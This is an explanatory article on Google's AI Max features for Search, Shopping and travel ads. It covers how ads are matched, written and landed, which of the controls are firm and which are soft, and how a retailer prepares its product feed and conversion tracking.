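# Google's AI Max for Shopping and travel ads: how it works, how to use it and whether it pays

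## Search, Shopping and travel ads, and what Google announced in April 2026

AI Max is a set of AI features in Google Ads, the system through which companies buy advertising on Google. When an advertiser turns it on, Google shows the ads on searches that the advertiser never listed, writes some of the ads' text, and chooses which page of the advertiser's website opens after a click. Google launched AI Max in May 2025 for Search campaigns, which mainly carry text ads. (A campaign is a group of ads that share a budget, bidding method and settings.) On 30 April 2026, Google announced that it would extend AI Max to Shopping campaigns, which show retailers' products with a picture and a price, and to the special ad formats that hotels and other travel companies use.

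In the older way of buying ads on Google, the advertiser made most of these choices by hand.

### How an advertiser buys a click

When someone searches on Google, Google holds an auction among the advertisers whose ads are eligible for that search. Each advertiser has a bid, the most it will pay for one click. Google orders the ads by Ad Rank, a score that combines the bid with other factors, including an estimate of the quality of the ad and the page it links to, so the highest bid does not automatically win. Google's help page on the auction lists six factors in all, including how close the contest is. Two ads with similar Ad Ranks have a similar chance at a position. As the gap grows, the higher-ranking ad wins more often but may also pay more per click.

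The winner often pays less than its bid. Suppose two shops have equally good ads, and one bids $5 while the other bids $2. The higher bidder only has to beat $2, so it pays about $2.01, and it would pay the same if it had bid $3. Google uses these amounts in its help page on click prices. If the lower bidder has the better ad, the winner must pay enough to match that ad's rank, though normally no more than its own bid. A shop can therefore lower its costs by improving its ads.

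In a Search campaign, the advertiser chooses which auctions to enter by listing keywords, the phrases it wants to bid on. Each keyword has a match type, a rule for how close a search must come to it. With the keyword "tennis shoes", exact match may show the ad on searches with the same meaning or intent, such as "shoes for tennis". Phrase match may also show it on searches that include that meaning and add to it, such as "white tennis shoes for women". Broad match covers all of these searches as well as related ones, as Google's *About keyword matching options* explains. Advertisers can also list negative keywords to keep their ads off searches they do not want.

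A search term is the words a person types or speaks. Much of the work of running a Search campaign has been reading lists of search terms, adding the good ones as keywords and blocking the bad ones.

### Product feeds and hotel prices

Shopping campaigns use a product feed instead of keywords, so a retailer with ten thousand products doesn't need an enormous keyword list. The retailer uploads the feed to Google Merchant Center, a separate Google service, and links that account to Google Ads. The feed is a file that describes each product by its attributes. Google's *About Product data* gives condition, availability and price as examples. Google matches a search to a product in the feed and builds the ad from the same file. The ad shows a photo, title, price and store name, according to Google's *About Shopping ads*.

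The retailer can still leave products out, bid more for some than for others, and add negative keywords. But the wording of the feed strongly affects which searches a product appears for, as keywords do in other campaigns. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, gives the example of a shopper who searches for "comfortable loose-fitting linen trousers for summer". A feed that describes the fit and the weight of the material gives Google much more information to match with that search than one that holds only a product name and a price.

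Hotels have a further difficulty because the price of a room changes with the night, the length of the stay and the number of guests. A hotel or booking site therefore sends Google a price feed, which it must keep up to date. Google uses the feed to show a price for the traveller's chosen dates, with a link to the booking page.

For years these ads needed their own campaign types. Hotel, flight and car rental advertisers worked with separate bidding systems, reports and feed connections (PPC Land, 2026). A hotel chain might run one campaign for text ads and another for priced listings, then compare the two by hand. Google had already begun to combine the two formats by October 2024, when it let all hotel advertisers worldwide add travel feeds to their Search ads, so that prices, available dates, ratings and images could appear with the text.

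### What a click is worth

A conversion is an action that the advertiser counts as a success, usually a sale or a booking. Suppose a shop spends $1,000 on ads and gets 500 clicks at $2 each. Of those 500 visitors, 25 buy something, and each spends $160. The shop has 25 conversions and $4,000 in revenue. Two ratios follow:

- CPA, or cost per acquisition, is ad spend divided by conversions: $1,000 / 25 = $40.
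- ROAS, or return on ad spend, is revenue credited to the ads divided by their cost: $4,000 / $1,000 = 4, or 400%.

Neither ratio measures profit. If this shop keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, a ROAS of 4 only just covers the advertising. Both ratios count every sale that Google credits to an ad, even when the buyer would have come to the shop anyway. More conversions in a Google Ads report may therefore mean more sales, or only more credit for the same sales.

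Most bidding no longer needs a person. With automated bidding, which Google calls Smart Bidding, the advertiser can set a target CPA or a target ROAS, and Google sets a bid for each auction based on its estimate of how likely the searcher is to convert and how much the sale would be worth. In the example above, one click in twenty led to a $160 sale, so the average click brought in $8. At a target ROAS of 4, a simplified calculation gives a bid of $2 for that click, or $4 if the searcher is twice as likely to buy.

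Lowering the target raises the bids. At a target of 3.2, the average click is worth a $2.50 bid, and the shop wins more auctions at a lower return. Retailers sometimes want this for a few days. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Adds Shopping Campaigns To Promotion Mode Eligibility* that they can now lower the target ROAS of standard Shopping campaigns for a short sale, with an optional extra daily budget.

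The results of automated bidding depend on the conversions it is set to aim for. If a shop gives newsletter sign-ups the same value as sales, the system will bid as much for a likely sign-up as for a likely sale. This matters more once AI Max widens the range of searches, because nobody at the shop has reviewed the new searches beforehand and the bid is the main limit on spending on poor ones.

Performance Max is Google's most automated campaign type. The advertiser supplies a budget, a goal, text and images, and a product feed if it has one. Google then places ads across Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and its other services. Digiday's *The Rundown* describes AI Max as a middle ground that uses the same underlying AI within the narrower scope of a Search or Shopping campaign. Standard Shopping campaigns have offered more control over products and bids than Performance Max does, and retailers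 who kept them for that reason are the natural customers for AI Max for Shopping.

### AI Max before April 2026

Keywords work best when people search in short, predictable phrases. *Unlock next-level performance with AI Max for Search campaigns*, Google's May 2025 launch post, gives the example of a clothing brand that bids on "red midi dress" with exact match. Its ad doesn't appear when someone searches for "colorful midi dresses for spring and summer". With broad match, the ad might appear, but its text would still be about something slightly different.

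AI Max combined three features to deal with this. Search term matching matches ads to searches beyond the keyword list. Text customization, an existing tool under a new name, writes headlines and descriptions. Final URL expansion sends people who click to the page on the advertiser's site that Google judges most relevant.

Google also had its changes to Search in mind. AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above the ordinary results, and AI Mode, a conversational version of Search, both invite longer questions. Brendon Kraham, a Google vice president who works on search ads, told reporters in April 2026 that AI Max and Performance Max were the best ways for ads to appear there, according to AdExchanger's *Google Touts Its AI Ad Tech Adoption And New AI Max Features* (2026). Exact and phrase match keywords are also eligible there when the search expresses direct commercial intent, according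 to a Google help page updated on 28 October 2026 and cited in Schwartz's *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews & AI Mode* (2026).

Most sources, including PPC Land's timeline, date the launch to 6 May 2025, although AdExchanger puts it at 30 April. Google planned to begin the beta, or trial version, later that May. On 10 September 2025, Brandon Ervin, a director of product management at Google Ads, announced in *Get greater control and smarter optimization with AI Max* that the beta was open to all advertisers worldwide. He also introduced a built-in experiment for testing AI Max.

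AI Max for Search left beta on 15 April 2026. The post announcing this, *We're upgrading Dynamic Search Ads to AI Max* (Ervin, 2026), also set out plans to move several older tools into AI Max automatically. One of these is Dynamic Search Ads, which matches searches to an advertiser's web pages without keywords.

### The announcement of 30 April 2026

Two weeks later, Google marked AI Max's first year with the post *AI Max Turns 1 with new ways to steer performance* and shorter posts on Shopping and travel. The announcement had four parts.

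Google's largest announcement for retailers in April 2026 was AI Max for Shopping campaigns. Google's *Adapt your Shopping campaigns to modern Search with AI Max* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who asks, "What are the best high-quality clothes for lounging?" The question names no product, so a campaign that responds to product names will probably miss it. Google plans for AI Max to draw on details in the product feed, such as fabric softness, durability and fit, and to write ad text that answers the question. Final URL expansion can then send the shopper to another relevant page of the site.

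The Shopping version also has its own feature, optimal format selection, which lets Google choose between a text ad and a Shopping ad, whereas standard Shopping campaigns have historically served only one type of ad. A retailer who does not want text ads can turn off final URL expansion, which restricts the campaign to Shopping ads. Existing controls over products and bids remain. Performance Max already had page and format selection, and Google said it would also add text customization for Shopping ads to Performance Max.

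For travel companies, Google announced Search campaigns for Travel, which bring travel feeds and formats into ordinary Search campaigns. In *Meet travelers in the moments that matter with Search Campaigns for Travel*, Google promised a "single buying door" to replace the separate campaign types. Advertisers can now use travel feeds for text ads and keywords for travel formats, whereas feeds and keywords were mostly separate before. Reporting is also combined, down to the search term, so a hotel can see which searches brought bookings without combining several reports itself. The new campaigns also offer AI Max, which PPC Land notes was not available in the dedicated travel campaign types.

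The travel post was short. On the day it was published, Google did not answer three questions that PPC Land listed for hotels: whether Google would move existing campaigns automatically, whether price feeds would carry over without changes, and what would happen to bidding settings.

AI Brief, the third part, lets advertisers instruct AI Max in ordinary language. They can write messaging guidelines about what the ads should or should not say ("never mention prices" is one of Google's examples), matching guidelines about which searches to seek or avoid, and audience guidelines about whom to reach and with what message. Google shows sample ads and searches so advertisers can correct the instructions before committing to them. It planned to release AI Brief in English for Search campaigns over the following months and for Performance Max and Shopping later, so retailers in the Shopping beta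 would have to start without it.

The last part, text disclaimers, was for advertisers in regulated industries, who often have to include certain wording in every ad. They could already do so with text customization, but only if they left final URL expansion off. Google said the new disclaimers would guarantee the required text even with final URL expansion on, and would arrive within weeks.

### Who could use it, and how many did

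Search Engine Roundtable (2026) and Search Engine Journal both reported that the Shopping and travel versions were starting as closed betas, worldwide and in all languages. Google decides which advertisers can join a closed beta, and Search Engine Journal reported that most advertisers did not have the new versions yet and might wait weeks or months for a general release.

The closed beta was easy to miss because Google's own Shopping post invited retailers to "upgrade to AI Max in one click" and did not mention it. The post did not describe a phased rollout either, so PPC Land took the option to be broadly available. Most retailers who opened their Shopping settings that day did not have the option. Search Engine Journal suggested that they use the wait to improve their feeds and landing pages, check their conversion tracking and review their negative keywords, all of which they can do whether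 or not they ever adopt AI Max.

The same caution applies to the claim that "hundreds of thousands" of advertisers use AI Max. In a post of 15 April 2026, Ervin used that figure for advertisers "already scaling their Search campaigns with AI Max". Google announced the Shopping and travel versions 15 days later, so the figure cannot be evidence that retailers or hotels had adopted them.

Google repeated the figure at a press briefing earlier in the week of the second announcement, according to AdExchanger. In its main post on 30 April, Google gave no number and called AI Max its "fastest-growing AI-powered Search ads product". It had already used that phrase in Google (2025), its review of the year's advertising products. A young product can grow very fast from a small base, so the phrase is little evidence of how many companies use AI Max and none of whether it pays.

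AI Max for Search had moved well past a small trial by July 2026. More than 500,000 advertisers were using it by then, compared with four million for Performance Max in April, according to Shopifreaks' *Google says AI Max opens billions of previously unmonetized searches to ads* (2026), a newsletter report on Google's quarterly call with analysts. But a count of advertisers doesn't show how much of their budgets they spend through AI Max. A company that tries it in one small campaign may count the same as one that uses it everywhere.

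As of December 2026, AI Max for Shopping is still an optional beta, although Search Engine Roundtable reported in July that more advertisers were finding it in their accounts. Google is further along with travel ads. *Google Hotel Campaigns To Be Migrated To Search Campaigns For Travel* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google is already moving Travel campaigns to Search campaigns for Travel and has scheduled Hotel campaigns to follow from the fourth quarter.

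## How AI Max chooses searches, text and pages, and how to limit it

Google introduced the Shopping version of AI Max with the example question "What are the best high-quality clothes for lounging?" The question also suits the Search version, which Google has documented in more detail. Suppose someone asks Google this question, and a clothing shop has turned on AI Max in a Search campaign but has never listed the phrase as a keyword. Google has to work out whether the shop sells anything that fits, which of its ads should enter the auction, what the ad should say and which page should open after a click.

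In its help page *How AI Max for Search campaigns works*, Google describes AI Max as a layer on top of an existing campaign. The shop keeps its budget, keywords, ads and ad groups, which are smaller units within a campaign that each hold the keywords and ads for one theme. It has one ad group for loungewear and another for sportswear.

Turning on AI Max enables search term matching, text customization and final URL expansion, and the shop can then switch off any of them.

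### Matching the search

Search term matching uses two methods. One is broad match, which expands on the shop's existing keywords. For example, the loungewear ad group might contain the exact match keyword "cotton lounge set". That keyword alone would not match the lounging question, which has a wider meaning, but broad match can. It sometimes matches searches that are quite different from the keyword. In an example from Google, the broad match keyword "low carb diet plan" can bring up an ad for someone who searches for "mediterranean diet books". Google may also consider the person's recent searches, the shop's ads and landing pages, and the other keywords in the ad group, so two people who ask the same question may see different ads.

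The other method needs no keyword. Google analyses the shop's ads and web pages and looks for searches that fit them. If the shop has a page about soft loungewear, Google could match the lounging question to it even if none of the shop's keywords were similar to the question.

Google names these inputs but does not publish how much each one counts or how closely a search must fit to qualify. The shop also can't get a full list of the new searches in advance. It finds them in its search terms report after its ads have appeared.

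Search term matching does not work with manual bids because it relies on signals from automated bidding, according to Google's AI Max FAQ. Google also warns that AI Max won't be effective in a campaign with too small a budget. If a shop already spends its full budget every day, new clicks would mostly replace clicks it was already buying.

### Choosing among the shop's own ads

A large account often has several keywords or campaigns that fit the same search. If they lead to the same website, Google lets only one keyword into the auction, so the shop's keywords don't bid against each other. Google's help page on prioritization gives the order, with a skydiving school as the example:

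1. An exact match keyword that is identical to the search comes first. If someone searches for "skydiving license" and the school has that phrase as an exact match keyword, the keyword has priority over every phrase or broad match keyword and over Performance Max.
2. Next comes a phrase or broad match keyword that is identical to the search. An identical search theme, which is a phrase that an advertiser gives Performance Max as a hint, has the same priority.
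3. If nothing is identical, Google's AI picks the most relevant ad groups. For "skydiving certifications near me", it prefers an ad group about licences to one about advanced courses, because "certifications" is closer in meaning to "license" than to "courses".
4. If several candidates are still equal, the ad with the highest Ad Rank enters the auction.

Google defines "identical" narrowly. A misspelled search counts if it matches the keyword once Google has corrected the spelling. Plurals and synonyms don't count, and "license for skydiving" is not identical to "skydiving license". Matches without a keyword can never be identical, so they compete equally with keywords that differ from the search.

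An exact match keyword has guaranteed priority only on searches that repeat it exactly. Hardly any shop will have the lounging question as a keyword, so relevance and Ad Rank will decide which ad goes forward. If the shop also runs a Performance Max campaign, that campaign may be chosen. This will happen more often as people ask longer questions, which rarely match a keyword exactly.

There are exceptions even for identical keywords. A campaign that is short of budget can't always enter the auction, and Google temporarily deactivates keywords that almost nobody searches for. A keyword also can't trigger an ad if Google has disapproved all the ads in its ad group, or if the searcher is outside the campaign's target area. The order doesn't apply to Shopping campaigns, so a Shopping ad may appear next to the shop's text ad on the same search, even when the text ad comes from an identical exact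 match keyword.

To keep control of their most valuable searches, advertisers can add them as exact match keywords. Adalysis, which makes software for managing search ads, gave this advice after its tests found that AI Max was taking impressions (appearances of an ad) from exact and phrase match keywords, according to the trade news site Search Engine Land. This can make AI Max appear to have found searches that the advertiser already had.

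Google's campaign-wide broad match setting gives broad match keywords the same priority as exact match keywords, but they lose that priority when the campaign moves to AI Max. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads AI Max Keyword Prioritization For Exact Match* (2026) quotes a note about this that Google added to its documentation. Google advises affected advertisers to add exact match copies of the keywords. They can also convert the old keywords to exact match, but this deletes the keywords' past statistics.

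### Keeping ads off the wrong searches

The simplest way to limit matching is to add negative keywords, which Google respects when AI Max is on. For example, "clothes for lounging" is close to "lounge chairs", so a shop that sells no furniture can add "chairs" as a negative keyword. Match types work differently for negative keywords than for ordinary ones, so blocking one word doesn't necessarily block every word with a similar meaning.

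The shop can also turn off search term matching for a single ad group. It might leave matching on for loungewear, where people describe what they want in many ways, and turn it off for a small ad group where it has already found the profitable searches.

The shop can use brand settings to keep its ads off searches for brands it lists (brand exclusions) or restrict them to searches for those brands (brand inclusions). Inclusions would rule out the lounging question because it doesn't mention a brand, so they suit a campaign that sells only particular brands. If a campaign has both, exclusions take priority.

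An advertiser using a brand list doesn't have to type every spelling, because Google recognises a brand's misspellings and its names in other languages, according to Google's *About brand settings for Search and Performance Max*. But a company may trade under names with no word in common, such as Google, YouTube and Alphabet. The advertiser should list each of them, because the most general name will "often, but not always" cover the rest. If a brand is missing from Google's library, the advertiser has to request it, and Google adds only brands that meet its criteria, such as having a logo, a trademark or a domain name.

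Many advertisers use brand exclusions for their own name. People who search for a shop by name were probably going to visit it anyway, and the shop may already have a separate campaign for those searches. If AI Max takes over those searches, the shop may pay more for customers it already had, and the AI Max results will look better than they should. Search Engine Land's *Google appears to be testing new branded search controls* describes a setting in some advertisers' accounts that can limit ads to searches without brand names. Search Engine Land could not tell whether Google was launching the setting or testing it.

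If a shop turns off AI Max altogether to reduce its risk, its brand exclusions also stop working, and its ads could appear again on the brand searches it had blocked. Google restores the old settings if the shop turns AI Max back on. Advertisers who want brand inclusions have little choice about using AI Max, because Google requires it for any new brand list in a Search campaign, according to Google's *Apply brand inclusions to search campaigns*.

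Locations of interest let an advertiser reach people by the place they are interested in, even if they are far away from it. This is useful to a hotel in Lisbon, whose guests may be searching from Berlin. The control also works on matches made without keywords, where the hotel can't rely on a keyword containing "Lisbon". It would do little for the clothing shop, because the lounging question doesn't involve a place.

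### Writing the ad

Google next chooses the ad's text. In a responsive search ad, the standard text ad in Search campaigns, the advertiser supplies several headlines and descriptions, which Google calls assets. Google picks a combination of them for each search. Text customization adds more assets.

Google draws the new text from the shop's website, the landing page, the existing ads and the keywords in the ad group. It copies some of the text from page titles and descriptions, and its generative AI writes the rest from the content of the landing page. Google's *About text customization in Search campaigns* gives the example of a phone seller who supplied lines such as "The new Smart Phone 7" and "Order online and pick up today", to which Google added "Trade-in offers available" and "Several colors to choose from". For the lounging question, Google might take a phrase about soft, heavy cotton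 from the clothing shop's page and use it as a headline.

Google shows a generated line only if it predicts that the line will do better than the shop's own. On the page that describes this rule, Google does not explain whether "better" means more clicks, more sales or something else. The difference matters because a headline can attract many clicks from people who don't buy.

Google checks each line of text for accuracy and promises that it will be relevant to the advertiser's products, so a page about shampoo should not produce a headline about makeup. But Google also tells advertisers to watch their ads for accuracy and to make sure that their websites are correct and lawful. A claim on an old, forgotten page can end up in an ad. Google promises to refresh the text within 48 hours of a page change, so if a sale ends on Monday morning, an ad could still mention it on Tuesday.

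The shop can't edit a generated line. It can remove one, but the line may already have appeared by then. To set rules in advance, the shop needs text guidelines, which Google opened to all advertisers as a beta on 26 February 2026 (Grover, 2026, *We're expanding beta access to text guidelines for all advertisers globally*). These guidelines apply only to text that Google generates, so they don't affect the shop's own headlines.

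Google's *Use text guidelines with Performance Max and Search campaigns (beta)* describes two kinds of text guideline. One kind, term exclusions, bans exact words or phrases, up to 25 per campaign. An expensive loungewear brand might ban "cheap" and "low cost". Each ban applies only in the language it is written in, so excluding "cheap" doesn't exclude the Japanese word for it. Term exclusions can't block prices either, so Google may still write "Shoes for less than $50" even if the shop bans the dollar sign.

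For that, the shop needs a messaging restriction, such as "Don't generate assets with prices". A campaign can have up to 40 of these restrictions, which cover ideas and tone and apply in every language the ads use. They work best when each states one clear requirement and includes an example. Google lists "My ads should bring joy" as too vague. It also can't use "If possible, talk about the ingredients of our chocolates", because its model accepts only hard requirements.

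Google also applies new guidelines to text it has already generated and removes whatever breaks them, so a careless rule can remove many good lines at once. Google's example of a rule that may be too broad is "Don't include any pricing information", which could also remove promotions and savings.

### Choosing the page

The advertiser normally decides which page an ad opens. In this example, the shop's loungewear ad opens the page for a cotton lounge set, but the person asked about clothes for lounging in general. With final URL expansion, Google can send that person to the shop's full loungewear page instead.

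Google looks for the page on the site that it predicts will perform best, among those that are relevant to the search and fit the ad group's theme. Google does not publish how it scores pages or how much better another page must be to replace the shop's choice. Final URL expansion works only when text customization is on, because the shop's own text may not fit the new page.

The most relevant page is not always a good place to sell something. An article on choosing fabrics for loungewear might fit the question very well but lead to no sales. The shop can use URL exclusions to rule out its articles, job advertisements and returns policy as landing pages.

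Google describes URL inclusions as a way to add pages that final URL expansion has missed, so they don't restrict ads to the listed pages. A shop that wants to keep people on a few pages can exclude the others or turn final URL expansion off.

Final URL expansion and URL inclusions both weaken pinning, an older control that lets an advertiser keep a headline or description in a fixed position. When Google picks a different page, it may drop the pinned text, on the grounds that the text may no longer suit what the person wants. Google advises advertisers who depend on pinning to use neither feature.

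Final URL expansion can also break links. Many advertisers use a tracking template, which adds information to a page's address to show where a visitor came from. The template should contain a placeholder that Google fills with the address of the page it chooses. If the template contains a fixed address instead, everyone may land on that page. If the placeholder is in an unusual position, visitors may get an error page, and the advertiser still pays for those clicks. Google recommends testing the template before turning on AI Max.

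Once Google has a text and a page, it combines them into an ad and enters it in the auction against other advertisers.

### Giving instructions through AI Brief

Most of these controls block something. AI Brief lets the advertiser describe what it wants, in messaging, matching or audience guidelines. The shop could explain that it makes expensive clothes for people who work from home, or that it would prefer searches about fabric quality to searches about fashion. When an advertiser starts using AI Brief, Google automatically moves any existing text guidelines into the messaging guidelines.

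Google's *How AI Brief unlocks asset optimization at the scale of Search* gives an example of a matching guideline for a garage: "Match users interested in high-precision engine tuning. Avoid users seeking basic oil changes." This would be hard to express in negative keywords, because the unwanted customers use many of the same words as the wanted ones. Text guidelines don't cover it either, since they apply only to the ad's wording.

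As an audience guideline, the clothing shop might write, "For people who work from home, mention that our clothes look smart on video calls."

If the preview in AI Brief includes searches for cheap pyjamas, the clothing shop can rewrite its guideline before spending anything. But the preview contains only samples, so a good preview doesn't prove that every later search or headline will follow the instructions.

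An interviewer asked Ervin how Google could guarantee that ads would follow a brand's guidelines. He said that term exclusions were guaranteed to keep the listed terms out of every generated asset. With broader guidance, such as an instruction to stress a company's environmental work, he said Google follows the theme but leaves the AI "enough wiggle room" to adapt the message. PPC Land likewise describes matching guidelines as softer than negative keywords or URL exclusions, and compares them to a brief for a media planner. Google's example guideline, "prioritize searches for healthy pantry staples", does not stop the AI from matching ads to other searches.

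AI Brief began to appear in US English in May 2026. *Google Ads New AI Max Reporting For Search Ads Journey* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google added Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish in September. It mentions messaging, creative guidelines and audiences in those languages but not matching guidelines, so advertisers should check whether they have those too. For now, AI Brief works with AI Max in Search campaigns. Google's product page, *AI Brief*, lists Performance Max and AI Max for Shopping as coming later.

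### When an ad must include a legal line

A clothing shop can tolerate an occasional odd headline, but a mortgage lender has a more serious problem if the law requires every ad to include a line such as "Your home may be repossessed if you do not keep up repayments on your mortgage."

Before Google introduced text disclaimers, the lender could pin that warning, but the pin was reliable only if final URL expansion was turned off. With it on, Google could decide that a page about remortgaging suited a search better than the lender's chosen page and drop all the pinned text, including the warning. The lender would then be running an illegal ad.

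A text disclaimer puts the line in the first available description space, ahead of any text the lender has pinned there. Once Google has approved the disclaimer, Google guarantees that it will appear in every Search ad in the campaign, whichever page Google chooses. Search Engine Roundtable reported that advertisers began to find the feature in their accounts in June 2026 and that it also works in Search campaigns without AI Max.

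According to Google's *About text disclaimers for Search ads*, a disclaimer can have no more than 90 characters, and despite the guarantee, Google may in rare cases cut it short, for example when someone uses a large font. The repossession warning has 79 characters, so it fits, but a full statement of interest rates and fees would not.

The greater risk is that Google disapproves the disclaimer, because the ad can keep running without it. If the ad has a pinned description, Google then uses that instead, but it may not appear either when final URL expansion is on. The lender also can't add a disclaimer until it has created the campaign and the ad. It would be sensible to keep a new campaign paused until Google has approved the disclaimer, and to check the approval again after every change.

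### Which limits are firm

Google's wording suggests that some controls block something outright, while others are instructions that its AI has to interpret. The table also lists the level each control works at, because a campaign-level rule applies to every ad group in the campaign.

| Control | Level | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Search term matching off | Ad group | Firm |
| Text customization or final URL expansion off | Campaign | Firm |
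| Negative keywords | Campaign or ad group | Firm for the terms they cover |
| URL exclusions | Campaign | Firm |
| Brand exclusions | Campaign | Firm for brands that Google recognises |
| Brand inclusions | Campaign or ad group | Firm for brands that Google recognises |
| Term exclusions | Campaign | Guaranteed for the exact words in generated text |
| Text disclaimers | Campaign | Guaranteed after approval, with rare shortening |
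| Messaging restrictions | Campaign | Google treats them as requirements, but its AI must interpret them |
| Matching and audience guidelines in AI Brief | Campaign | Guidance that the AI weighs |

The reliability of messaging restrictions is the hardest to judge. Google asks advertisers to write them as hard requirements and removes generated text that breaks them. But an AI has to interpret what a sentence implies to enforce a rule like "Don't imply our products are discounted", and it may sometimes be wrong. Ervin's guarantee covered only term exclusions, not messaging restrictions.

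An advertiser should therefore use a firm control wherever a mistake would be serious. If the clothing shop sells nothing for children, it should add negative keywords for children's clothes rather than rely on a matching guideline. If a rival's name must never appear in its ads, it should add the name to its term exclusions. AI Brief is better for preferences, where an occasional failure to follow the instruction does the shop little harm.

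### Ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode

A long question like the one about lounging is also likely to bring up an AI Overview or to come from someone using AI Mode. Google has used this to argue for AI Max, so it matters which ads can appear in either place without AI Max.

Google can place ads above, below or inside an AI Overview. According to Google's *About ads and AI Overviews*, it uses its existing auction system for ads above and below the overview, where existing text and Shopping ads can appear in every market that has AI Overviews. An ad inside the overview must fit both the search and the AI-written answer. Google's example is the search "why is my pool green and how do I clean it". The person hasn't asked for a product, but if the answer recommends vacuuming the pool, Google may show an ad for pool vacuum cleaners.

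Until recently, exact and phrase match keywords could not bring an ad into that space. Google's ads liaison, Ginny Marvin, confirmed this for exact match in December 2025, Search Engine Land reported. An advertiser needed broad match, AI Max, Performance Max, Dynamic Search Ads or a Shopping campaign, so a retailer already running a standard Shopping campaign qualified without AI Max.

Google then relaxed the rule. In September 2026 it began what Marvin called a "small experiment" with exact and phrase match ads in AI Mode, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Tests Serving Search Ads With Restrictive Match Types* (2026). The help page update of 28 October covers AI Overviews as well as AI Mode, and *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google has confirmed the change is live.

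The new rule applies only to searches with direct commercial intent, such as Google's example, "pool vacuum cleaners". Google still excludes exact and phrase match keywords from what it calls contextual matching on broader exploratory questions. A shop with the exact match keyword "pool vacuum cleaners" can now appear when someone types those words in AI Mode, but it needs one of the broader methods to appear for the question about the green pool. Google has not published a test for telling the two kinds of search apart. The lounging question is somewhere in between, because the person wants advice about things to buy.

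This weakens the case for using AI Max to get ads into Google's AI search, because advertisers can appear there without it. AI Max still offers a wider range of questions, though broad match or Performance Max can provide some of that range too. Whether a shop should use AI Max depends on what those extra questions are worth to it.

Once their campaigns qualify, advertisers have little control over whether their ads appear in AI Overviews or AI Mode. Before the October update, Google's page on AI Overviews said that advertisers could neither target ads to the overviews nor opt out of them, and that Google did not report their results separately. According to *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026), AI Mode has no opt-out either. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google extended AI Mode ads to ten more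 countries on 28 October, including Australia, Canada and India, and planned to add Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom before the end of the year.

Some industries can't advertise inside AI Overviews. Before the update, the same page excluded ads in sensitive fields, including finance, healthcare, alcohol and gambling. Under that rule, the mortgage lender's ads couldn't appear there even with AI Max, however carefully it set up its disclaimer.

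Exact match keywords also lose their automatic priority in AI Mode and AI Overviews, because Google doesn't consider any search there technically identical to a keyword. Google's AI instead chooses the ad group most relevant to the person's overall intent. The search term in the shop's report is Google's best approximation of that intent and may not be what the person typed.

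## Turning on AI Max in a Shopping campaign

In a Shopping campaign, AI Max lets Google make more use of the product feed, rewrite product titles and, if the retailer allows it, show text ads as well as product ads. It doesn't expand a keyword list, because Shopping campaigns don't have one. The clothing shop from the last section also runs a standard Shopping campaign, which is the example here.

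### Getting access

AI Max for Shopping is still in beta, so a shop may not have the option yet. It was in closed beta in April 2026, and access had widened by July, when Arpan Banerjee and Thomas Eccel posted screenshots of the new settings on LinkedIn, according to Search Engine Roundtable. In late August, Google was testing an extra report for it. TechWyse, a marketing agency that summarized Google's help pages in *AI Max Is Moving Into Shopping Campaigns*, says nothing in them suggests that standard Shopping campaigns are about to disappear.

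The shop can check whether it has access by looking for the AI Max switch in a Shopping campaign's settings. The preparation comes first whether or not the switch is there.

### Preparing the product feed

Suppose the shop sells a grey cotton lounge set for $160. The table shows two ways it could describe the set in its feed.

| Field | Thin entry | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Lounge Set W GRY 4471 | Women's Cotton Lounge Set, Relaxed Fit, Grey |
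| Description | Two-piece set. | Long-sleeved top and wide-leg trousers in heavy brushed cotton. Soft inside, loose at the waist, pre-washed to limit shrinking. Smart enough for video calls. |
| Material | (blank) | Cotton |
| Store pickup | (blank) | Available |
| Price | $160 | $160 |

Both entries describe the same product, but the full one gives Google a reason to show it for many more searches.

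| Search | Thin entry | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| "grey lounge set women" | Probably, if Google can read the abbreviations | Yes |
| "What are the best high-quality clothes for lounging?" | Only the word "lounge" fits | The fabric and fit are relevant |
| "soft loungewear that won't shrink in the wash" | Nothing to match | The set is soft and pre-washed |
| "comfortable work from home clothes that look smart on camera" | Nothing to match | The description mentions video calls |
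| "loungewear I can pick up today" | Nothing to match | The shop offers store pickup |
| "light loungewear for hot weather" | Google can't tell | A poor match, because the cotton is heavy |

In the last search, the sparse entry might leave the shop paying for a click from someone who wants thin summer clothes. The full entry gives Google a reason to leave the set out.

These matches are plausible but not certain. Google also reads the shop's website and might find the missing details there. It does not publish how much weight it gives each field. TechWyse reports, however, that Google's help pages describe the feed as a deeper database from which AI Max can extract details such as waterproofing, stability or store pickup.

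The product details have to be true. Google checks the titles it generates against the retailer's product data, so the check can't catch a mistake in that data. If a feed calls a water-resistant boot "waterproof", Google could put the false claim in a headline, and the headline would pass the check.

For Shopping ads in AI Overviews, Google advises retailers to keep descriptions, prices, promotions, shipping and returns up to date, and to supply enough varied, good-quality images. It gives similar advice for Performance Max, where it also tells retailers to check that Google has approved their products, since disapproved products won't bring in any sales.

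A shop with ten thousand products can't rewrite every entry at once. It could start with its best sellers, then move on to products whose advantages don't show in the feed. The lounge set is in the second group, since its heavy cotton is the main reason to pay $160 for it.

The shop should finish the first batch of changes a few weeks before it turns on AI Max. A better feed can raise sales even without AI Max, so a shop that does both in the same week won't know which one helped.

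### Checking pages and conversion tracking

In an ordinary Shopping campaign, a click opens the page of the product in the ad. With final URL expansion, Google can also send shoppers to category pages, new-arrivals pages and buying guides. The shop should therefore check pages it has never advertised, because its loungewear category may begin with six sold-out items, or a guide from two winters ago may recommend products the shop no longer stocks.

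The shop should then place a test order, starting from a category page, and check that Google Ads records one sale with the right value. Errors here can be expensive. In the example from the first section, an average click brought in $8 of sales, so a target ROAS of 4 led to a bid of $2. If the shop's website reports every sale twice, the same click appears to bring in $16, so Google bids $4. The shop's reports would then show a ROAS of 4 when the real figure is 2.

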